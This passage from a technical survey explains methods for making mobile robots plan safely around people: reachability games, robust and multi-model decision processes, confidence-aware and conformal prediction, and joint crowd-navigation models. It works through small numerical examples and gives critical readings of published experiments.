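The planner can account for the robot's later reactions by working backwards from failure. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines the *backward reachable tube* as the set of states from which a disturbance can force the system into failure within a given time, despite the controller's best effort. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The tube contains every combination of positions and headings from which one pilot could bring the aircraft too close, whatever the other did.

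This makes safety a zero-sum game between the robot and everything it does not control. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the equation that describes the game in continuous time. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the version for discrete time steps:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the joint state of the robot and the other agent, u is an action the robot can take, d is an action the other agent can take, and f(x, u, d) is the state one step later. The margin g(x) measures how far the present state is from failure and is negative in a failure. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the robot acts to maximize it and the other agent acts to minimize it.

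If V(x) is zero or more, both terms inside the outer minimum are also zero or more. The first means that nothing has gone wrong yet. The second means that the robot has at least one action that keeps V at zero or more, whatever the other agent does. After the robot takes that action, the same argument applies to the next state, so the robot can avoid failure indefinitely. If V(x) is negative, the other agent can force a failure.

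In a small example, a robot and a person face each other on a line divided into cells. Each turn, the robot can change its speed by one cell per turn, up to a maximum of two, and then moves, while the person can come up to two cells closer. The robot fails if it overlaps with the person while it is moving. The margin g is the number of cells between them while the robot moves, and some large positive number once it has stopped.

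At speed 1 the robot can stop within the turn, so V equals the gap. At speed 2 it must first slow to 1, and in that turn the robot moves one cell and the person up to two, so V is the gap minus 3. At speed 2 with a gap of two cells, V is −1, so the person can force a collision even though they haven't collided yet. With a gap of five, V is 2, but the robot must still slow down at once, because if it kept its speed, the gap could fall to one cell, where V is −2.

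In the formula, the robot moves first and the other agent replies. Bansal and colleagues call this an instantaneous informational advantage, and explain that the disturbance does not have to react to anything. One of the possible events will be the worst for whatever action the robot chose. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) uses the term "virtual adversary" for an opponent that picks the worst human behaviour the system's uncertainty allows. A robot can therefore plan this way without assuming that the nurse means harm, even though the same mathematics describes a pursuit.

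V depends heavily on how the designer defines failure. If any contact counted as failure, V would be negative everywhere in the corridor, because the person is faster than the robot and the game has no time limit. Counting a stopped robot as safe avoids this problem, but then a robot that stops in a fire exit also counts as safe.

### What the computation costs

The classical way to find V is to divide the state space into a grid and apply the recursion at every point until the values stop changing. With 100 points per dimension, a robot's heading and speed together with one person's relative position make four dimensions and 100 million points. A second person adds two dimensions and brings the total to a trillion points, and a third brings it to ten thousand trillion. Hu puts the practical limit at seven dimensions. Even with only a few state variables, one solution can take seconds to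 minutes according to Derajić, which is too slow for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives.

One option is to split the problem into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a way to do this that gives exact answers for some larger systems, including a ten-dimensional model of a hovering drone. Another option is to consider people one at a time. This works if the robot always escapes by braking, because braking protects it from everyone at once. It is not enough if the robot escapes by swerving, since swerving away from one person may take it into another.

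Many recent systems train a neural network to approximate V instead. This loses the guarantee, because the argument above holds only if V is right at every step, and a network's output can have the wrong sign in states it rarely saw in training. Derajić reduces this risk by using the fact that V can never exceed g in the recursion. His networks learn only the difference between them (the 3 in the cell example) and subtract it from g, which is measured directly. However inaccurate the network is, the robot never classifies a position inside a known obstacle as safe. It can still misjudge states in which a collision has not happened but can no longer be avoided.

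Hu tested a learned filter of this kind in a simulation of a car meeting a person crossing the road. The filter allowed for any permitted action by the person, and a second network had learned to play the person as an adversary. A trial failed if the car hit the person or left the road. In 1,000 trials, the car avoided failure 77.7% of the time but completed its task only 37.6% of the time, so the filter's overcaution did not keep the car safe. An exact solution would have prevented failure in every trial that began in a safe state, so the failures must have come from approximation error or from starting states that were already unsafe.

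### When the probabilities are uncertain

Worst-case reasoning can also apply to probabilities. The POMDP planner described earlier needed to know how likely a nurse is to notice the robot in the next second, and used a figure of one in five. If the engineer knows only that it lies between one in ten and two in five, a *robust Markov decision process* can use the whole range. (A Markov decision process is a POMDP in which the robot can observe the full state.) Its value is

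V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) under P ]

where U(s, a) is the set of plausible probability distributions for the next state s′ after action a in state s. The planner looks for the policy that does best when the least favourable distribution applies.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) reports that most algorithms for such problems assume *rectangularity*, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state or each state-action pair. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but the resulting worst case can combine assumptions that can't all be true at once.

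Suppose the hospital robot has to pass two doors. One ward manager thinks that someone will step out of the first door with 20% probability and that nobody uses the second. Another thinks the reverse. Under either view, the robot has a 20% chance of meeting someone. A rectangular planner uses the worse figure at each door and calculates a 36% chance of an encounter, which neither manager believes. If the robot takes a detour whenever the risk exceeds 30%, it will take one here, though both managers would call it unnecessary.

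Bovy and colleagues avoid this by keeping each expert's model whole. Their planner finds a single policy that maximises the worst-case reward over a finite set of POMDPs, and the adversary must choose one model and stay with it.

The set can also shrink as evidence comes in. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, apply this to an unmanned aircraft that watches several locations, each with an unknown type of threat. The planner starts by allowing for every type on a prepared list, then drops those that no longer fit its observations. They report that in simulation it earned higher mission rewards and was detected by the enemy less often than a fixed worst-case planner or an ordinary one. Their guarantee on expected value holds only while the true threat type remains on the list. An enemy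 that behaves harmlessly for long enough might therefore lead the planner to drop its true type, which is a risk for any security robot that narrows its list this way.

### Missions as games

The games so far concern only whether something bad happens, but a delivery robot also has to finish its job. *Linear temporal logic* lets a designer state both requirements in one formula, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An example is "always avoid collisions, and eventually have every parcel in the loading area".

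*Reactive Integrated Mission and Motion Planning* (Partovi, Rodrigues da Silva and Lin, 2017) models such a mission as a turn-based game. In its warehouse example, one robot brings objects to scanning areas and the controlled robot has to move them to transport areas. The planner represents the possible arrangements of objects and robots as nodes in a graph. The controlled robot moves at some nodes, and the environment, which includes other robots and possibly people, moves at the others.

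For a mission that only has to reach a goal, a computer can solve the game by working backwards. It starts with the arrangements in which the mission is complete. It then adds every arrangement where it is the robot's turn and at least one move leads into this set, and every arrangement where it is the environment's turn and all moves lead into it. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. If the starting arrangement is in the final set, the robot has a *winning strategy*, a rule that completes the mission whatever the environment does within the model. Engineers call such a strategy correct by construction. More complicated formulas need nested versions of the same search.

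A winning strategy is guaranteed to work only within the model. Partovi and colleagues assume that the environment's behaviour is uncontrollable but known, and that moving obstacles have a maximum speed. If the model allows a person to stand in front of the loading area forever, no winning strategy exists and the software reports that the mission is impossible. The obvious remedy is to assume that people eventually move away. The formula then becomes "if people eventually move away, the parcels eventually arrive". If the person never moves, any behaviour satisfies this formula, including driving in circles. A careful designer will therefore keep collision avoidance outside the "if", so that it is required whether or not the person moves.

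A project at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) aims to make such guarantees less rigid. Its strategy templates let a robot adapt to people as it works and ask them for help only when it could not otherwise guarantee its long-term goal. Politely asking the person at the loading area to move may well be a better design than making a stronger assumption about what they will do.

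### What happens when an assumption fails

Hu's experiments also show that such a guarantee depends heavily on assuming the right limits on the person's actions. A second filter in the same study narrows those limits based on what the car has observed. In 475 of 20,000 simulated trials, the person's actions went outside the inferred limits, and 338 of those trials (71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 (0.5%) failed.

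Fixed physical limits can fail in the same way, although people probably exceed them less often. The hospital robot allows for only 2 m/s, so it brakes when a person is 2.48 m away. If someone runs toward it at 3 m/s, they collide about 0.7 s after it starts braking, while it is still moving at 0.3 m/s. For a light robot, that is a fairly gentle failure. Raising the limit makes such collisions less likely, but the robot then needs much more clear space. Hu's model allows a pedestrian 2 m/s along the road and a Segway rider 8 m/s. A hospital robot that allowed for 8 m/s would need 8.48 m of clear corridor between itself and anyone approaching, so it would have to brake before the example begins.

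Other researchers tighten the limits by making assumptions about how people behave. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) assumes that pedestrians are rational and "abide by the road code", and describes this assumption as somewhat strict. The resulting safety claim no longer covers pedestrians who step out against the lights, even though the car most needs to be ready for them.

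Even so, worst-case planning has two advantages over the forecasts in the previous section. The same speed limit covers both a thief and a distracted visitor, and a safety inspector can check it against measurements, whereas a learned model of human attention is hard to check that way.

The objection to planning against the worst case is that the robot may become useless. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) illustrates this with a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and two automated cars. Conventional reachable sets for the pedestrian are so large that neither car can proceed. A robot that freezes in this way also lets anyone nearby control its progress, for example by walking slowly in front of it to stop a delivery.

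A worst-case planner may also be hard for bystanders to predict. The rule "stop if anyone could reach you" is simple, but bystanders cannot see the boundary at which it applies. In a simple car model that Bansal and colleagues work through, the best steering response is always full left or full right. A robot that applies the optimal response only when it reaches the boundary will drive normally, then suddenly brake or turn as hard as it can, often because of someone who was never going to get in its way. Slowing down earlier takes longer but gives people warning, and the recursion has no term that accounts for this benefit.

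### Opponents who make mistakes

Between a perfect adversary and an ordinary forecast lies the opponent of *bounded rationality*, who prefers harmful actions but does not always find them. In the *quantal response* model, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(harm / α)

where α is a temperature. Suppose a pedestrian can block the robot or step aside, and blocking does one unit more harm. At α = 10 the pedestrian blocks 52% of the time, almost at random. At α = 1 the figure is 73%, and at α = 0.2 it is 99%. As α approaches zero the model turns into the worst case.

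In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) use this idea to train a simulated Unitree GO1, a four-legged robot. In their method, Hi-QARL, a navigation network chooses the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and a locomotion network converts these into positions for its twelve joints. The adversary is a moving obstacle that controls its own sideways speed and earns reward by getting close to the robot.

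Training against a perfect adversary from the start often fails because the robot loses too consistently to learn much. Hi-QARL starts with an obstacle that moves almost at random and gradually lowers α. To control the pace, it requires the robot's average return to stay above a threshold and allows the distribution of α to change only slightly at each update.

The researchers then tested the robot in a maze with a highly rational moving obstacle and two randomly placed static obstacles, a layout it had not encountered in training. They compared Hi-QARL with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains against an adversary without the gradual schedule, and with training against a static or a randomly moving obstacle. Over ten random seeds, the paper reports "robustness" of 0.39 ± 0.09% for Hi-QARL, 0.13 ± 0.01% for RARL and 0.0% for the other two.

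The printed success rates of 0.39% and 0.13% are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, meaning 39% and 13%, since a rate of 0.39% would make the method useless. If so, training against a gradually improving opponent tripled the success rate, but the robot still failed in about six trials out of ten. The two simpler training methods scored zero, which suggests that practice against static or random obstacles prepares a robot poorly for one that deliberately obstructs it. All the tests were in simulation, and the method can handle only one obstacle in front of the robot at a time.

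A further difficulty for robots among the public is that the model can represent hostile or indifferent people, but not someone who sees the robot coming and steps aside. Hi-QARL uses bounded rationality only as a training aid. It lowers α toward zero, so the finished robot still prepares for the worst. A designer could stop at a higher α to represent people who are merely inattentive. But at any positive α, a harmful action is at least as likely as a harmless one that is otherwise similar, so the pedestrian in the example blocks the robot at least half the time.

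## Adjusting caution to how well people are predicted

A robot can take a middle course between worst-case planning and trusting a forecast by using the forecast but varying how much it relies on it. It leaves less room around people who have been moving as expected and more around people who have not.

### Inferring confidence from recent steps

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a *noisily rational* pedestrian, who usually but not always takes the step that best serves a goal. The probability of action u at position x is proportional to

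exp(β · Q(x, u))

where Q is the value of the action to the person. This is the quantal response formula again, with the person's own benefit in place of harm and β in place of 1/α. In their running example, Q is minus the length of the walk to the goal if the person begins with that step.

Suppose the person is 10 m from a lift. A 1 m step straight toward it keeps the total walk at 10 m, while a 1 m step to the side makes it 11.05 m. At β = 10, the forward step is about 36,000 times as likely as the sideways one. At β = 0.05, the forward step is about 5% more likely, and the forecast spreads in all directions.

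Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model predicts the person, whereas researchers traditionally read it as the person's rationality. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, but the detour fits the model only if β is low. The robot therefore keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed step.

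Suppose the robot in the corridor starts with equal confidence in two models of the person. The reliable model gives a 95% probability that the person keeps right at each step, and the unreliable one gives 50%.

| Latest observation | Probability that the reliable model applies | Chance of a swerve next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 28% |
| Keeps right | 0.66 | 21% |
| Keeps right | 0.78 | 15% |
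| Keeps right | 0.87 | 11% |
| Swerves | 0.41 | 32% |

After three confirmations, the probability of the reliable model is 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.5³), or 0.87. The swerve multiplies the reliable model's share by 0.05 and the other's by 0.5, which lowers that probability to 0.41. The predicted region widens, and the forecast's weight on the robot's side of the corridor rises from 11% to almost a third. The robot needs four more confirmations to bring the reliable model's probability back to at least 0.87.

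A long run of good behaviour would make this update slow. After twenty confirmations, the person would have to swerve six times in a row before the robot favoured the unreliable model. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly back toward equal weights between observations, so that older steps count for less. If the robot moves its belief 5% of the way toward equal weights before each step (an illustrative rate), its confidence never exceeds 0.97. One swerve then lowers it to 0.65 and a second to 0.15.

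A visitor who has just stepped around a wet patch may notice the robot keeping farther away from them than from the person beside them, for no visible reason.

### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them in a simulation in which a small four-rotor drone had to cross the same space. They compared an adaptive version of the drone, which inferred its confidence β, with versions that fixed β at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions were about equally safe and quick. When people detoured around a spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It also didn't come as close to people as either fixed version did, and it arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's model, all three versions kept similar distances, but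 the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people in the spill test, possibly because the planner accepts any position with a collision probability of up to 1%. The room was 3.66 m square and the zone to avoid around the person was 0.3 m square. If a forecast were spread evenly over the whole room, the probability of the person being in any given 0.3 m square would be only 0.67%, so the planner could let the drone fly anywhere. (This calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the test, because the drone's allowance for its own tracking error enlarges the square.) A wider forecast makes a robot more careful only while the probability at each spot stays above the threshold. Designers should check how their planner behaves when the forecast gives almost no information about where someone will go.

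The planner can also approve paths whose total risk exceeds the 1% limit, because it saves time by estimating the risk of an entire path from its riskiest single moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

People in replayed recordings cannot react to a drone, which matches the paper's assumption that people do not respond to the robot. This assumption is cautious to the extent that people help avoid collisions, but it does not account for people who startle or move into the robot's path.

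### Forecasting faster, for more people

Confidence-aware forecasts were slow to compute, so earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each walker gets a goal and a value of β sampled from the robot's current belief, then takes noisily rational steps toward that goal. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, and their resulting positions form the forecast.

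A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 s on the graphics processor and 2.493 s in uncompiled Python on an ordinary processor, which is where the paper gets its claim of a 300-fold speed-up. Compiled code on the ordinary processor took 0.229 s, so in a fairer comparison the graphics processor is about 29 times faster. The difference still matters in the corridor, where the gap closes by 46 cm in 0.229 s and by less than 2 cm in 0.008 s.

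The researchers then had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while people walked to randomly chosen goals. With five people present, the robot updated its three-second forecasts 11 times a second and averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a faster local planner, it made 45 forecasts a second and reached 1.1 m/s.

Some of the settings would need to change in a hospital. The planner penalised a position only when the probability of collision reached 10%, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used. If the slower planner found no collision-free path within 0.1 s, the robot kept following its previous path, even though people had moved since. The forecasts for several people also filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers removed fast movements from the forecast for anyone standing still. That change probably helped the robot get through the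 room, but it leaves the robot badly prepared for someone who suddenly starts moving.

Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They don't say how many near-misses occurred, and they didn't run the same trials with slower forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that the method can keep up with five people, but not that the extra speed made anyone safer. People also often adjusted their movements to the robot, and the model doesn't account for this.

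### Worst-case reasoning over likely actions

All of these forecasts depend on exact probabilities, which nobody knows for real pedestrians. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use the probabilities only to discard actions that fall below a likelihood threshold δ. Their planner treats the remaining actions as equally possible and computes the reachable set for them. Each action would also change the robot's belief, and therefore which actions count as likely next, so the computation has to track the belief along with the person's position.

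With a threshold of δ = 15% in the corridor, the planner ignores swerves completely after three confirmations, because the probability of one is then 11%. After a swerve, the probability of another is 32%, so the reachable set includes it again. With δ = 5%, the planner would never ignore swerves, because even the reliable model gives them a 5% chance. Setting the threshold slightly too high therefore removes all protection against the first swerve.

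The restricted reachable set helps when the model is modestly wrong. In one simulation, the robot assumed that a person was heading for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A full Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The restricted reachable set included that space because walking straight ahead was fairly likely under the model, and the robot passed safely. The researchers demonstrated the same situation with a real robot and a human participant.

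The threshold applies to each action separately, not to the whole path. A path of five actions with a 20% chance each has a probability of about 0.03%, yet it stays in the set, which makes the set larger than it needs to be. Conversely, a single action below the threshold removes every path that contains it. The set is therefore guaranteed to include everywhere the person could get to using only actions that really are likely for them, provided the belief classifies all of those actions as likely.

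The same computation can give the time a robot needs to recognise what kind of person it has encountered. Bansal and colleagues considered someone who either walks nearly straight or moves in random directions. The robot began with a 10% belief that the person was the straight walker and needed to reach 90%. This took 3.2 s if the person walked exactly straight, and 11.2 s if they kept to a heading 15 degrees off, the least informative heading that still counted as likely. The encounter in the corridor lasts only 3 s, so at that rate it would end before the robot reached 90%, even if the person walked exactly straight.

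The researchers propose that the robot stay safe under both hypotheses until the longest possible identification time has passed. Their printed formula takes the smaller of the two hypotheses' maximum times, but a robot that must be safe under either one needs the larger. Someone who understood the method could prolong the robot's caution by walking at a slight angle.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no model of why people do what they do. It measures how wrong a forecast has been in the past and turns those errors into a safety margin. For the hospital robot, the procedure could go like this:

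1. Fix the forecasting method, and record 99 encounters that played no part in training it.
2. For each encounter, note the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions over three seconds.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% target, take the 95th smallest, because 95% of 99 + 1 is 95.
5. In the next encounter, keep clear of everything within that distance of the predicted path.

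The added 1 accounts for the next encounter, which will produce a hundredth error. If all orderings of the hundred errors are equally likely, the new one has the same chance of landing in each of the hundred places, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. This is true whatever the shape of the error distribution and the quality of the forecast, but a poor forecast produces a large margin. The corridor leaves 1.4 m between the robot and the person, so the robot could pass if the 95th smallest error were 0.6 m but would have to wait if it were 1.5 m.

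The method guarantees coverage only on average, over both the recordings and the next encounter. If a hospital repeated the procedure many times, with 99 new recordings each time, the next person would stay within the margin at least 95% of the time. The true coverage of the margin from any single set of 99 recordings typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Higher targets need more data. A 99% target already uses the largest of the 99 errors, and for a 99.9% target the method needs at least 999 recordings to give a finite margin.

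The argument also requires *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the data are equally likely. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) points out that data from a controlled system do not meet this condition, because each state depends on earlier states and on the controller's actions.

Predicting people is also difficult because the margin changes how the robot moves, which changes how people walk. Suppose the 99 recordings come from a robot that moved briskly, and the new margin makes it hesitate. If one person in ten now cuts in front of it and ends up outside the margin, coverage falls from 95% to about 86%. The hospital could record new errors with the hesitant robot, but the margin calculated from them would change the robot's behaviour again.

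Adaptive conformal prediction handles such shifts by recalibrating as the robot works. It widens the margin after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses settles near the target. This guarantee is weaker for any one person, because the misses could all happen in a single afternoon.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction counts a person who strays 1 cm outside the margin the same as one who strays a metre. *Conformal risk control* replaces the count with any bounded loss that does not grow when the margin does. In its basic form, it picks the smallest margin m for which

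[ L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B ] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(m) is the loss in past encounter i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the acceptable average. B stands in for the next encounter, which might turn out as badly as possible. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 recordings and an α of 0.05 allow at most four misses, and the margin is the 95th smallest error again.

The result changes if the loss is the distance by which a person strays outside the margin, capped at 1 m. If the acceptable average is 2 cm, the 99 recordings may contain a total overrun of up to 1 m. That could be ten overruns of 10 cm, which are probably harmless, or one overrun of 1 m, which could well mean a collision. A designer who cares more about the second case needs a loss that grows faster than distance.

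Gonzales and colleagues apply the method to a control barrier function, a constraint that limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of a safe region. The robot evaluates this constraint using a predicted human action, so the value may be wrong. Their loss is the amount by which this error exceeds the margin. The calculation gives recent data more weight. Because the data are not exchangeable, the guarantee contains an extra term, which they say is difficult to compute in practice. A small neural network then learns to choose a margin based on the current situation.

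They tested this in two simulations. In the first, a robot met one person head-on 100 times, and the person passed on the left or right at random. The second used crowds generated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians, with 100 runs in each of five layouts. The table gives percentages for the head-on encounters first, then for the crowds.

| Method | Collisions | Constraint violations | Reached the goal |
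|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 16.0 / 38.8 | 57.0 / 81.4 | 100.0 / 96.4 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0.0 / 10.2 | 1.0 / 49.0 | 14.0 / 31.6 |
| Adaptive conformal margin | 2.0 / 3.0 | 15.0 / 53.2 | 78.0 / 84.8 |
| Sampling-based planner | – / 34.4 | – / 81.2 | – / 77.6 |

The adaptive margin gives the best compromise between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. The fixed margin prevented collisions in the head-on test, but the robot failed to reach its goal 86% of the time. In crowds, the fixed margin led to more collisions than the adaptive one, possibly because a robot that stays longer in a crowd encounters more people.

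But the adaptive version missed its 99% safety target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to the neural network's imperfect estimates of the margin. With the paper's settings, the theorem also guarantees safety with a probability of only 1%. To turn a bound on the average error into a probability, the theory adds a second margin of α/γ (ignoring the term for exchangeability), where γ is the permitted chance of failure. The paper sets α to 0.01 and γ to 0.99, but a 99% guarantee needs γ = 0.01 and therefore a second margin of 1. In these simulations, that would keep a stationary robot at least 1.41 m from a stationary person, instead of 1 m. The printed algorithm does not appear to add this second margin at all.

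Even a valid 99% guarantee would cover only one time step of 0.1 s, and the head-on encounters lasted 80 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, only 45% of encounters would be free of violations.

### Margins that follow the forecast's own uncertainty

A forecasting network can also estimate its own error for each movement. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, trained a network to predict the position of a person's palm up to one second ahead, along with a variance. A robot arm kept a minimum distance from the hand, plus an allowance that grew with the predicted uncertainty. They capped the allowance at the minimum distance, so the required gap could at most double.

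To make the tests repeatable, a second robot arm moved a wooden hand upward at up to 1 m/s while the first arm swept back and forth above it. The researchers ran each method five times and counted breaches of the safety boundary by more than 1 cm. A standard barrier function averaged 43 breaches per run, a predictive one that ignored uncertainty averaged 13.3, and the new method averaged 0.2. The new method finished in 5.9 s, as quickly as the standard one.

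With a human operator, the averages were 94.3, 34.3 and 2 violations, based on one person and three runs per method. The new method's result, 2 ± 3.5, is consistent with two runs with no violations and one with six, in which case the average would not match any single run.

The network's estimates were accurate for ordinary errors and less so for large ones. Its 90% and 95% intervals contained the true position 90.7% and 94.3% of the time, but its 99% intervals contained it only 97.6% of the time. Busellato and colleagues call this shortfall modest, but it means the hand was outside the interval 2.4% of the time instead of 1%, more than twice as often as intended.

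They also describe the variance as *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. But a network trained this way mainly learns how much hands varied after similar movements in its training data. It may give a wrong forecast with low variance when a movement is unlike any in that data. The inferred β has an advantage here because it falls when the forecast has failed, whatever the reason, though only after the failure.

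### People whom the average leaves out

An average guarantee can hold while giving some people no protection. Suppose one visitor in a hundred deliberately steps into the robot's path and always ends up outside its margin. If the margin works for 96% of the others, overall coverage is still just over 95%, so a 95% guarantee is met even though the margin fails for every visitor who deliberately steps into the path. The same arithmetic applies to people who aren't trying to obstruct the robot, such as a running child or a patient with an unusual gait.

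Recordings may not include such people. If they make up 1% of visitors, there is a 37% chance that 99 recorded encounters include none of them. A hospital could calibrate separately for each group, but a 95% target needs at least 19 recordings per group, and the robot would have to know which group a person belongs to before the encounter. It may be able to identify children or wheelchair users in advance, but it can't identify someone who looks like any other visitor until they step out.

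Someone who behaves this way on purpose can also choose a movement after seeing how the robot reacts, so past errors are a poor guide to the next one. Confidence-aware prediction can be exploited in a similar way. In the version of the corridor example with forgetting, a person who keeps right for long enough lowers the predicted chance of a swerve to about 7%. If the swerve would cause a collision, a planner with a 1% limit on collision risk would still leave room for it, but one with the 10% limit from the trials by Lu and colleagues would not.

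A sensible design would therefore let confidence affect the robot's speed and comfort margins only above a floor set by worst-case reasoning. In the corridor, the worst-case passing speed is 0.5 m/s, and confidence in the forecast could justify raising it to 0.8 m/s. If the forecast were wrong, the robot would have slowed to 0.3 m/s by the time the person reached it, whether the person swerved carelessly or deliberately.

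## Planning on how people will react

Two people walk side by side toward a hospital robot, evenly spaced across a 2.4 m corridor. Each person is 50 cm wide, which leaves three gaps of about 47 cm, too narrow for the 50 cm robot. Even with a perfect forecast of their paths, the robot would find no way through. In practice, the two would move a little closer together, leaving the robot about a metre to pass.

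Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, argued that robots freeze in crowds because their planners don't model people and robots avoiding each other jointly, and that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty has much to do with it. In their argument, even a "perfect" forecast is the path each person would take if the robot were not there. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument and notes that most earlier navigation algorithms had no model of this joint avoidance.

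### A joint model of robot and crowd

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. Their method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over paths for the robot and for each person, then multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(all paths) = (1/Z) · ψ(all paths) · p(robot's path) · p(person 1's path) · p(person 2's path) · …

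For every pair of agents and every moment, ψ contains a factor 1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²), where d is the distance between them, α sets the strength of the effect and h sets the safety margin. Combinations of paths that bring two agents close together become improbable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

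Suppose the robot and one person approach each other. On its own, the robot would stay in the middle with 60% probability and keep right with 40%. The person's probabilities are 70% and 30%. Let ψ be 0.05 if both stay in the middle, 0.3 if only one does, and 1 if both keep right.

| | Person stays in the middle | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays in the middle | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.021 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
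| Robot keeps right | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.120 |

After rescaling, the probability that the robot and the person both keep right is 43%, up from 12% without ψ. This is now the most probable outcome, although each would rather stay in the middle. The robot keeps right and expects the person to do the same.

The planner thus chooses the person's movements as well as the robot's, and its calculation includes no penalty for being wrong about the person. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) defines a person's flexibility, or willingness to compromise, as the spread of their predicted path. The planner could therefore judge a person to be accommodating just because the sensors track them badly. The confidence-based planners in the previous section instead leave more room around people they predict badly, which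 seems safer.

### The cafeteria trials

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the joint model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s had to cross the 6 m between a buffet and a pizza counter. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. They attempted around 800 runs over about three months and completed 488.

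An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The researchers counted such a run as unsafe, so the figures below count emergency stops, not collisions. They compared a planner that predicted each person separately with two versions of the joint model, one allowing for several possible destinations per person.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
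|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint model, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint model, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper, which concludes that cooperation models improve safety by a factor of up to 3.3. But the joint planners had a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds. To correct for this, the last column shows the results after reweighting the paper's counts so that every planner faces the same mix of densities as the one with separate predictions. The better joint model's advantage then falls to a factor of two, which is still substantial. At the highest densities, all three planners usually failed.

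Trautman and colleagues explain that the planner with separate predictions crept along the walls looking for free space and could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A simpler planner that only drove straight ahead and slowed for people was always safe, but it made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

Simulations can make a robot that relies on people's cooperation look better than it is. Trautman and Patel report that one version of the joint planner had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of a real crowd. They attribute the difference to simulated people getting out of the way too readily. Recorded people, as in the drone tests, cannot react to the robot at all, so the true rate of unsafe runs may lie between the two results.

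### Leader and follower

Unlike the joint model, a *general-sum game* separates the person's goals from the robot's by giving each agent its own reward. The game need not be zero-sum. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to go first, but both would lose from a crash.

The textbook solution to such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives two reasons not to compute one for driving. The calculation is intractable for continuous motion, and people tend not to follow Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. She replaces the full game with a *leader–follower* model, in which the robot commits to a plan and the person responds as well as possible:

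person's response to plan u = the action a that maximises R_H(x, u, a)

robot's plan = the u that maximises R_R(x, u, person's response to u)

Here x is the current state, and R_H and R_R are the human's and the robot's rewards. Sadigh learns R_H from driving demonstrations, using the inverse reinforcement learning described earlier.

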